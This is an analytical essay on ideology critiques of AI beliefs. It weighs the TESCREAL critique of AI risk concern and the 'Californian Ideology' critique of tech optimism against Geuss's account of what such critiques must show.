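# Ideology critiques of AI risk concern and of industry AI optimism compared

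## What an ideology critique claims and what it must show

An ideology critique explains a belief by its origins, the position of the people who hold it or the interests it serves, and offers that explanation as a reason to distrust it. In the public debate over AI, people who agree about little else have used such critiques against the same few beliefs: that AI may soon surpass human abilities, that it could then cause a catastrophe, and that it could also bring enormous benefits.

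On the left, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2024 that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in a second wave of eugenics, through a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises and builds on their case. *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It* (Wallens, 2026) argues that technology industrialists' warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. The US government also attributes calls for AI safety to ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that such calls spring from a "deep-rooted ideology" that is "pretty dystopian", meaning effective altruism. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the software company Palantir, also blamed effective altruism for needless panic, according to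 *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Ideology critiques also target AI optimists. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) attributes to AI executives the doctrine that technology-driven change is inherently progressive and better than any other way of solving problems. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) finds cult-like beliefs behind both the promises and the threats.

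These explanations conflict. According to Wallens, the warnings are cover for the industrialists who issue them. David Sacks, a Trump adviser whom Scribner also quotes, complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap American competitiveness. Each might be right about different people. Judging whether they are requires knowing what an ideology critique claims and what evidence would establish it.

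### The beliefs and the movements

*AI risk concern* is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that preventing this deserves priority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, holds a strong version of this view. It predicts that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human well-being, would "disempower and wipe out humanity", on purpose or as a side effect (quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, 2025). *Industry AI optimism* is the view, common among technology founders and investors, that fast and lightly regulated AI development will greatly benefit humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

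Many people hold both views to some degree. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes people who took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI can both advance humanity and do great harm. The worry also extends beyond effective altruism. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Some critics of effective altruism want more done to stop AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) faults the movement for growing too close to the AI companies.

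Four names recur in these disputes.

- **Effective altruism (EA)** is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. It traces back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Part of it now works on AI risk.
- **Longtermism** is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading threat to human survival, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes. But longtermism can also feed the optimists' case, if one thinks that a good long-term future requires advanced AI.
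- **Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.
- **Rationalism**, in this context, means a mostly online community devoted to reasoning better and correcting mental biases, with a long-standing interest in AI. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.

On the optimists' side the usual suspect is *accelerationism*, a family of views on which people should speed up technological or capitalist change.

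### Geuss's three senses of "ideology"

"Ideology" became a term of abuse early. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, recounts that the French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word in prison during the Reign of Terror to name a new science of ideas. Napoleon dismissed Tracy's circle as "dreamers" and "windbags", and later blamed them for his defeat in Russia.

Some social scientists still use "ideology" as a neutral term. In what the philosopher Raymond Geuss calls the descriptive sense, every human group has an ideology, because its members have beliefs, attitudes and habits, and saying so is not a criticism. The critics of AI beliefs use the word pejoratively. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Geuss asked what could make a set of beliefs ideological in this sense, a delusion from which its holders need to be freed. The relevant chapter, which Eagleton reprints, considers three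 kinds of answer.

The beliefs may have *epistemic* faults, meaning faults as claims to knowledge. People may present a value judgement as a statement of fact, or mistake the interest of their own group for the interest of everyone. They may mistake human activity for a natural process outside human control, as critics say people do when they call technology unstoppable. Or they may miss that a belief is self-fulfilling. If employers think the members of a group are lazy and treat them in ways that make them lazy, the belief comes true, but it cannot justify the treatment that made it true.

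A belief may also count as ideological because of its *function*, typically supporting unjust power. Geuss distinguishes supporting power from justifying it. People who think their rulers are ruthless and resistance is futile will stay quiet, but that belief doesn't make the rulers legitimate. Geuss points out a gap in this approach, since some power is legitimate and a belief that supports illegitimate power may still be true. A belief's function makes it a delusion only if its holders would give it up on learning that it has that function.

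The remaining answer concerns *origin*. The belief might express the experience of one social class, for example, or come from a hidden motive. Geuss is most wary of this answer because of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by how it arose. By itself, an unsavoury history is only a reason to examine a belief more carefully than usual. Geuss allows one possible exception. People might hold a belief from motives so unacceptable to them that, if they had to admit those motives, they would see that they had no reason for the belief at all. Geuss leaves open whether such cases exist. Philosophers now debate similar questions under the name of *debunking arguments*, according to which a belief lacks support because the process that produced it was insensitive to the truth.

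According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the critical theorists of the Frankfurt School, the German tradition Geuss was examining, combine all three. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss's definition of a critical theory as one that gives people "a kind of knowledge inherently productive of enlightenment and emancipation". Because a critical theory promises knowledge, it needs evidence. A belief can be nasty or insensitive, and worth giving up for that reason, without being a delusion. But a critic who calls it ideology in the pejorative sense claims to know something about it that its holders do not, and the holders may fairly ask how the critic knows.

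### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Geuss's senses are easy to confuse, so it helps to split a full critique into five claims. The first, which the others presuppose, is that the people criticised hold the belief (*attribution*). The genetic sense adds a claim about where the belief came from (*lineage*). The functional sense adds two claims, one about the conduct the belief causes (*influence*) and one about the benefit that sustains it (*function*). The epistemic sense adds the claim that the belief is untrue or unsupported (*falsity*).

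| Claim | What the critic asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The people criticised hold the beliefs ascribed to them. | Their own statements, private as well as public; surveys of the whole group |
| Lineage | The belief descends from an earlier, usually discredited, body of thought. | A documented chain of teachers, readings or organisations, and concepts that passed along it |
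| Influence | The ideology causes decisions that would otherwise have gone differently. | Comparison with similar people who lack the belief; records of deliberation; choices that cost the believer something |
| Function | The belief persists because it serves someone's power or profit. | A mechanism by which the benefit sustains the belief; decline of the belief where the benefit stops |
| Falsity | The belief is untrue or unsupported, whatever its origin. | Evidence and argument about the belief's own subject |

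Attribution is harder than it looks because critics often ascribe a whole bundle of beliefs to a whole movement, which takes more than a few quotations to establish. Geuss's account of a "world-view" suggests critics would need to show that members widely share the beliefs, that the beliefs fit together, that people do not give them up easily, and that they shape conduct on important matters. Evidence that one prominent member holds one part of the bundle and another member holds a different part does not show that the group holds all of it.

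An ideology critique also depends on whether the people it criticizes are sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ideology from deception and propaganda, because an ideology grows out of social conditions and cannot be explained by manipulation alone. In the week of Michael's remark about a deep-rooted ideology, Donald Trump said of the idea that AI will take over, "The whole thing is a hoax." That accusation differs from Michael's, because a hoaxer does not believe the story and so cannot also be deluded about it. Wallens's talk of concealed aims raises the same difficulty from the left.

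Function is the hardest of the five to establish. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, give the example of rain in a forest. Trees need the rain, but it does not fall because they need it. Similarly, a belief can benefit someone without existing or lasting for that reason. The social theorist Jon Elster objects that one can always think up some function for a belief after the fact, which makes the explanation impossible to refute. A known feedback mechanism from the benefit to the belief solves this problem, because the explanation is then an ordinary causal one.

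The philosopher Joseph Heath also objects that a simpler explanation may be enough. Marxists invoke ideology to explain why exploited workers do not revolt. Heath answers that revolt is cold, tiresome and dangerous, so each worker does better by leaving it to the others, whatever any of them believes. Buchanan and Levinson reply that an ideology can stop people from even considering revolt, so they never make Heath's calculation. This reply saves the concept of ideology, but the critic must still show in each case that the simpler explanation fails.

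### The mill owner

Suppose that the owner of a cotton mill runs a twelve-hour day and says that long hours build character. A critic calls this ideology.

*Attribution.* The critic must show that the mill owner holds the belief. She stated it in a speech at the opening of the town library, but her letters, or the hours she sets for her own sons, would be better evidence that she believes it. An inference from the twelve-hour day alone is weak, because she may have no theory of character and simply be matching the hours at the mill across the river. Even if she does hold the belief, that doesn't show that mill owners in general do.

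In a lineage claim, the critic traces the idea to old sermons on the idleness of the poor. The claim gains support if the person who holds the idea quotes those sermons or grew up in a chapel where ministers preached them. Resemblance alone adds little, since anyone who had been through a hard apprenticeship might reach the same view without the sermons.

*Influence* is whether the owner would run a shorter day if she didn't believe long hours were good for her workers' character. If owners with no opinion about character also run twelve-hour days, her belief probably changes nothing. A slump is a better test, because an owner who keeps long shifts for the workers' own good after they begin to lose money is acting on the belief.

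*Function.* The mill owner profits from long hours, but the critic must also show that this profit helps sustain the belief that long hours are virtuous. It would if, for example, mill owners paid for the town's newspaper and school, both taught that belief, and workers who learned it put up with the long shifts whose profits fund the newspaper and the school. Without some loop of this kind, her profit doesn't help explain why the belief persists.

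*Falsity.* None of this settles whether long hours build character. Settling that requires defining "character" (perhaps as steadiness or thrift) and comparing workers on long days with similar workers on short ones, ideally before and after a law that shortens the day for everyone. The epistemic faults Geuss describes suggest where the comparison could go wrong. If the owner sacks everyone who tires, the remaining workers will look steady because she selected them, not because long hours made them so. She would also be presenting a preference as a finding if "good character" meant only a willingness to work long hours.

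The critic could be right on the first four counts and wrong on the fifth. A belief could also be false without having a disreputable origin or benefiting anyone.

### What "the same standard" means

A union organiser negotiating with the mill owner believes that short hours build character, because people with free evenings read and go to meetings. This belief also has a history, helps to recruit members, and might be false. Holding both beliefs to the same standard means asking the same five questions about each and demanding as much proof before answering yes. The answers may still differ. The organiser may have good evidence and the owner none, and an even-handed inquirer would then say so.

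*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes opponents of AI safety who argue that tracing the funding behind concern about AI shows the concern has no basis in reality. Johnston then traces the money behind the backlash to industry insiders and political groups who amplify it for motives of their own, while granting that well-funded groups do promote the message of AI risk. If funding is enough to discredit one side's belief, it also discredits the other's. It is more defensible to say that funding justifies suspicion of both sides but doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

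The standard applies to the critic as well. Buchanan and Levinson ask how a critic living in a society pervaded by ideology can be sure that the critique is not itself ideological. One answer in the literature is that critics need no special vantage point, only ordinary methods of justification applied more rigorously. Buchanan and Levinson find this unsatisfactory because ideology may have distorted those methods or the facts they rely on. They put more hope in history. The first British abolitionists saw through their own society's racist ideology, so it is possible to do this, and researchers can study the conditions under which people succeed.

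The burden of proof stays with the critic, and larger claims need more evidence. A few citations are enough to show that some AI researchers have read transhumanist writers. But to show that AI risk concern would not exist without those writers, the critic would have to rule out every other way people might have come to worry about machines more capable than themselves.

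## The TESCREAL critique of AI risk concern

The best-known ideology critique of AI risk concern began as a paper about the people who want to build powerful AI. Late in 2022 Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in algorithms, asked Émile Torres to help her write about eugenic thinking behind the pursuit of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their drafts soon became unreadable. Each time the philosopher Nick Bostrom came up, they had to remind the reader that he was a transhumanist who had joined the Extropian movement, wrote about the Singularity, had close ties to rationalism and effective altruism, and co-founded longtermism. Other people needed similar lists. Torres strung the movements' initials together as TESCREAL, and from then on they could simply call Bostrom a "TESCREAList". They explained this in a public conversation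 in 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

"The TESCREAL bundle" came out in *First Monday* in April 2024. It was part of a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about AI projects and the financial ties between organisations, and scholarly histories of eugenics and transhumanism. This is a normal method for a history of ideas. It's a poor way to find out what thousands of ordinary AI researchers believe, but Gebru and Torres grant that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. They think the ideologies drive the race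 anyway.

Torres also writes from experience, having been a longtermist for years. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres describes leaving after reading scholars who weren't white men and finding the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than expected. Histories of utopian movements that turned violent also influenced the decision. Many of those movements had combined a vision of a perfect future with a broadly utilitarian morality, a combination Torres recognised in longtermism. As a former member, Torres can report what longtermists say among themselves, but saw only part of the movement.

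Parts of the critique are older than the acronym. Torres attacked longtermism in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021, and the philosopher Alice Crary has also criticised it as an ideology. The argument about eugenics starts from material such as an email that Bostrom wrote as a graduate student in 1996. Torres opened the Truthdig essay series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* with that email in January 2023.

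### The seven movements

The movements appeared in roughly the order of the letters in TESCREAL. The dates below come mostly from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and perhaps become "posthuman". | An essay by the biologist Julian Huxley (1957); an organised movement from the late 1980s |
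| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can expand without limit, through technology and free markets. | The Extropy Institute of Max More and Tom Morrow (1988) |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a "Singularity", after which change is too fast to comprehend. | The Extropian mailing lists of the 1990s; a bestseller by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and intelligent machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | *A Cosmist Manifesto* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) |
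| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about. | LessWrong, the website of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good. | Oxford, around Toby Ord and William MacAskill (2009–2011) |
| Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. | Oxford in the late 2010s, building on an essay by Bostrom (2003) |

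In a June 2023 essay for Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres described how the TESCREAL movements are related. Transhumanism is the "backbone", and the next three movements in the acronym are variants of it. On this account, rationalism arose because building a posthuman future would take many clever people, some of whom set out to improve their own thinking. Effective altruism developed when rationalists turned to ethics, and longtermism followed when effective altruists learned from cosmology how many people could exist in the future.

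Much of the evidence for the bundle is about individuals rather than ideas. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 and later founded LessWrong. He also hired Goertzel, who went on to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel got the term from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres assembles these connections in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the acronym. They are the sort of evidence a claim about lineage needs, because readers can check who worked with whom, and they establish that the movements' leading figures overlapped.

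Effective altruism fits the TESCREAL label least well, since its early focus was global poverty. Torres includes it mainly on the grounds that nobody can understand longtermism without it, and that people in Silicon Valley often say "EA" when they mean longtermism. These are fair reasons to include effective altruism in the history, but they don't show that someone who gives a tenth of their salary to poverty charities is a transhumanist.

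Torres has also defined "TESCREAList" in different ways. The 2023 essay first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one of them. In the later defence, Torres requires a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, and adds that Gebru may not agree. Someone who donates to reduce poverty and has rationalist friends might count under the looser 2023 definition but not under the later one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

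### The eugenic lineage

Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children (positive eugenics) and tried to prevent the "unfit" from having any (negative eugenics). California sterilised people under a negative eugenics programme from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a template.

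Supporters of the second wave of eugenics, which Gebru and Torres date to the 1990s, hoped to use genetic engineering and other new technologies to improve people within one generation, whereas selective breeding takes many. They say their aims have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave. Torres notes that their position is usually called "liberal eugenics", to distinguish it from the authoritarian kind, but doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

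Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. In his 1957 essay he wrote that humanity could "transcend itself" by controlling the mechanisms of heredity, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres reconstructs the reasoning as a short step from breeding the best possible human beings to creating beings that surpass humans. The lineage claim is strongest here because one man promoted both ideas at about the same time.

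Goertzel connects transhumanism to AGI. Gebru says that she had long noticed eugenic undertones in AI but expected the link to eugenics to be indirect. Then she read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, and found that he wanted to build "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity. She told Torres that she was surprised and saddened to find the link so direct.

Gebru and Torres also look for first-wave attitudes in the present movement, since an old connection shows little about people today. They cite 1996 messages in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence and members worried that the press would call transhumanists racists and neo-Nazis. Bostrom's email to the Extropian list made a racist generalisation about the intelligence of Black people and used a slur. He apologised in 2023, though Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence.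 Gebru and Torres also point out that several leading figures have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom they accuse of scientific racism.

Their other evidence concerns intelligence more than race. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people in the movement. The system deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120. Work on AI also raised a person's score, while work on global poverty or climate change lowered it.

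Gebru and Torres trace this preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists, who used tests to sort the fit from the "feeble-minded". The scoring system is better evidence than an old email because it is something an organisation did, and more recently. But an organisation could also overrate test scores because it recruits from elite universities. Knowing where the system's designers got the idea would help to tell the two explanations apart.

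### Why the fear belongs with the hope

Gebru and Torres extend their argument from people who want AGI to people who fear it by claiming that both attitudes come from the same picture of the future. They compare this picture to a religion, with a heaven and an end of the world. The transhumanist David Pearce imagined "paradise engineering throughout the universe". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes doom as the default outcome if an AGI's goals are wrong, but still recommends building one whose goals are right. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres presents two alternatives. Either superintelligence lets us become immortal and live in abundance, or we fail to control it and it may destroy us.

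Most people who hear the term *existential risk* probably think of everyone dying. According to Torres, Bostrom first defined it in terms of transhumanism and a year later widened the definition to include utilitarian considerations. Torres explains an existential catastrophe as any event that prevents us from creating a posthuman utopia with astronomical numbers of happy people in it. A world in which humanity survived for a million years without ever becoming posthuman could then count as a catastrophe. If the people warning about existential risk from AI mean this, a listener who agrees with them may be agreeing to much more than preventing human extinction.

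The numbers show why the wider meaning matters. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, living in computer simulations. Elsewhere he uses a more cautious figure, a 1% chance of 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives. Suppose that someone could reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>. The expected number of lives gained is

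10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup>.

About eight billion people are alive today, fewer than 10<sup>10</sup>. By this arithmetic, almost any reduction in existential risk, however tiny, outweighs anything one could do for the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Not every longtermist accepts such calculations, and people can worry about AI without relying on them. But the calculations explain how someone could sincerely rank a small chance of an AI catastrophe above present-day problems.

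Torres's most alarming example is Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by military force, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres attributes this view to longtermism, since survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild and eventually colonise space, whereas a hostile AGI would leave no survivors. Yudkowsky's remark that, with enough survivors, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday" gives that reading some support. But the conclusion doesn't require longtermism, because someone who cared only about people now alive, and was certain that AGI would kill them all, would also prefer a war that killed some of them.

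### Doomers and accelerationists

By 2023 the people Torres was writing about were publicly quarrelling. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky wanted AGI research stopped, while "accelerationists", including Marc Andreessen and the online movement effective accelerationism, wanted it to go faster. Organisations like the Future of Life Institute took a position in between, asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

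Torres argues that this was a quarrel within one ideology. Both camps look forward to a future of immortality, enhanced intelligence and settlement in space, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. According to Torres, Yudkowsky stopped assuming in the early 2000s that the Singularity would go well and started to worry that it could destroy humanity. Andreessen described himself for a while on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's verdict on effective altruists and effective accelerationists in a notice on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical."

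Gebru calls utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and her favourite example is Elon Musk, who has warned that AI could be a demon and has repeatedly funded efforts to build it. Gebru doesn't find this inconsistent, though many people do. Musk raised the alarm when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year he helped found OpenAI. In 2023, when OpenAI was tied to Microsoft, he signed the letter asking for a pause, and within months he announced his own company, xAI. Gebru concludes that he predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. In terms of the TESCREAL bundle, he is one of a group who think they must both build the good AGI and protect the world from the bad one.

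Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of media and technology, argued in *Prospect* magazine that the worldviews of powerful people, doomers and accelerationists alike, were crowding out more important conversations. If justice and equity governed the debate, he wrote, people would pay more attention to "whom AI systems include and exclude". His complaint doesn't depend on whether those worldviews have roots in eugenics.

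The thesis is harder to apply to scientists who came to AI risk concern from outside. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped create the machine-learning methods behind current AI, and Gebru agrees that neither belonged to the bundle. She attributes their alarm to contact with people who did. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Bengio, in her telling, had been talking to the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute before he suddenly became a "full-blown Doomer". Gebru also wonders whether scientists like to feel important, and perhaps some do. But a conversation can also change someone's mind because it contains a good argument, and knowing that Bengio spoke to Tegmark doesn't tell us whether that happened here.

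### From the ideology to the harm

Gebru and Torres trace the history of the TESCREAL ideology because they think that it has led companies to build a particular kind of system and that people are suffering now as a result.

Gebru and Torres's central argument is that an attempt to build AGI is unsafe from the start, because no one can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. To test whether a product is safe, an engineer needs to know what it is for. An engineer can test a program that identifies diseases in cassava leaves by showing it leaves, but AGI has no such specific task. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor wrote of software with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Companies trying to build AGI already sell systems with no defined scope. In 2022 Meta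 advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, once users had made the model produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

An engineer could accept this argument without caring about Francis Galton's eugenics. Gebru and Torres use ideology to explain why anyone would prefer an untestable machine to a set of testable ones. They argue that the builders want something like a god, which a specialized system, such as one for cassava leaves, could not be. Torres also acknowledges that Microsoft and Google expect to make money, but claims that profit is "only part of the picture".

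A general system also needs far more data and computing power than a specialised one. It therefore uses more energy, and the environmental damage falls hardest on marginalised communities. Developers are also less likely to know what such large datasets contain. LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. The race for AGI also draws resources from more modest and sometimes better projects. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete. But the large companies' models did poorly in those languages.

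Gebru and Torres also think that talk of almost-human machines helps companies avoid responsibility. If people believe a chatbot "thinks", they may blame it for its mistakes instead of the firm that released it. Such talk can also distract from the workers who make the chatbot presentable. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter them. Some said the work had left them mentally scarred.

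The last step in the argument, which is about the word "safety", bears most directly on AI risk concern. According to Gebru and Torres, companies that present AGI as a danger to humanity can present themselves as humanity's protectors and call themselves "AI safety" organisations "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". They think fear of AGI helps its builders by attracting resources and by drawing scrutiny away from what they are already doing.

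Gebru and Torres propose that developers build "well-scoped" systems with stated, testable purposes. This would rule out AGI whether or not it threatened extinction. They therefore oppose building AGI, as do the doomers they criticise. Their proposal is in one respect stricter, because many doomers would build AGI once they knew how to do it safely.

### The critique in 2026

Torres has since made larger claims for the acronym. *TESCREAL*, an entry for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, presents it as a way to criticise the AGI race through its "root causes", whereas other critics study consequences such as pollution or deepfakes. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres goes further, arguing that an exhaustive explanation of the race must refer to all seven ideologies and challenging critics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to explain it without them.

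The essay opens at an imaginary party in Silicon Valley. One guest expects AI to fill the galaxies with digital minds, another hopes to upload his own mind, and a third would be content for machines to replace humanity. "Eli", who works on AI safety, wants to stop the research until someone has worked out how to give a superintelligence human values, and then to build it as soon as possible. Torres argues that they all have the same goal, and that Eli differs from the others mainly over timing and whose values should prevail.

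It makes the case vividly and describes a position that some people in AI safety do hold. Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't use the word because the view is too obvious to mention, much as few people announce that the Earth is round. Shared assumptions do sometimes go unstated, but people who have never thought about transhumanism wouldn't mention it either. A survey could distinguish them from people who believe in it.

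Others in 2026 have made related arguments, though not always about the whole TESCREAL bundle. Nathalie Maréchal finds cult-like beliefs behind both the promises and the threats of AI, which parallels Gebru and Torres's pairing of utopia and apocalypse. Diana Wallens adds an accusation of bad faith by referring to concealed aims. Torres has moved in that direction too. In October 2025 Truthdig introduced Torres's essay on a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares by charging that the two "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety. This accuses them of deception, whereas the 2023 essay described believers in a secular religion.

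*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, is the most ambitious attempt to connect the critique to data. They combine the lineage traced by Gebru and Torres with the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing humanity, and has defined him in contrast to Black and Indigenous people, whom it casts as less than human. Silva and Oduro infer that a field that inherits this view will treat threats to "humanity" as catastrophes and harm to Black people as mere bias. They wrote down in advance what they expected to find in the research literature and which results would count against their expectations.

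One study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% over the period and overtook research on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro report a similar gap in AI developers' safety policies. Most of the policies set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

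The count of eight papers out of 2,182 is striking, but it partly results from the classification. Silva and Oduro put each paper in one category. They defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety research as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore usually count as ethics, even if a safety researcher wrote it. The counts still show that researchers working on catastrophic risk rarely mention race in their abstracts, and that their share of the field is growing. Eugenic roots could explain that neglect, but so could ordinary specialisation. To choose between these explanations, one could check whether technical fields without such roots, such as computer security, mention race more often.

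## Critiques of Silicon Valley optimism and accelerationism

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, described Silicon Valley's optimism as an ideology in *The Californian Ideology* (1995), almost thirty years before Gebru and Torres published their paper. They wanted to explain how California's hippies and its free-marketeers had come to agree. The two sides had fought in the street in May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then the state's governor, sent armed police to clear protesters out of People's Park in Berkeley, and one man died in the battle that followed. By the 1990s the heirs of both sides were reading *Wired* and expecting computer networks to set everyone free.

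### The Californian Ideology

Radicals who had read the media theorist Marshall McLuhan hoped for an "electronic agora", where anyone could speak without censorship and people would share information as a gift. Newt Gingrich's Republicans hoped instead for an "electronic marketplace", where anyone could become an entrepreneur and the state would shrink away. According to Barbrook and Cameron, Californians could believe in both because they were technological determinists, who thought new machines would bring about the good society by themselves, so nobody had to choose between the two versions or fight for either. Both camps also disliked the government, the left because it paid for weapons and the right because it interfered with markets.

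Barbrook and Cameron trace the appeal of this mixture to a "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and media workers, who were well paid and largely set their own pace but worked on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of another. A creed that combined hippie and business values suited their working lives. This is an explanation by origin, in Geuss's sense, and it comes from the Marxist tradition. Barbrook discusses the essay's debt to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* in an interview for Schneider's *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023).

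"The Californian Ideology" is strongest on the role of public money, which the ideology's believers overlooked. The British government gave £17,470 towards the Difference Engine, the calculating machine of the 1830s. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. For its first twenty years, the internet depended almost entirely on federal funds. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, California's libertarian capitalists joined a state-sponsored cartel to fight them off. In France, the state telephone company gave away terminals for its Minitel network from 1981, which led to millions of people booking tickets online.

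This is good evidence against the belief that private enterprise alone built the digital economy. Barbrook and Cameron go further, claiming that computers and the internet "could only have been invented" with massive state subsidies. A record of who paid can't quite prove that, although it's hard to name a company that would have maintained a network for twenty years without knowing its purpose.

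Barbrook and Cameron also accuse the optimists of ignoring racial inequality. Both camps promised a "Jeffersonian democracy", but Jefferson owned nearly 200 slaves. At Monticello he installed a dumb waiter that brought food up from the kitchen and spared him some contact with the people who had prepared it. Barbrook and Cameron saw something similar in the California of the 1990s, where professionals lived in guarded suburbs while non-union workers made chips in unhealthy factories and telephone companies neglected the poor inner cities. They also interpreted the search for artificial intelligence as a wish for a slave who could never rebel. They based that claim on a resemblance to Asimov's robot novels, whereas anyone could check their claims about factories and telephone lines. According to Tech Policy Press' *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*, the passage on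 Jefferson annoyed Californian readers on nettime, a mailing list about internet culture, more than any other.

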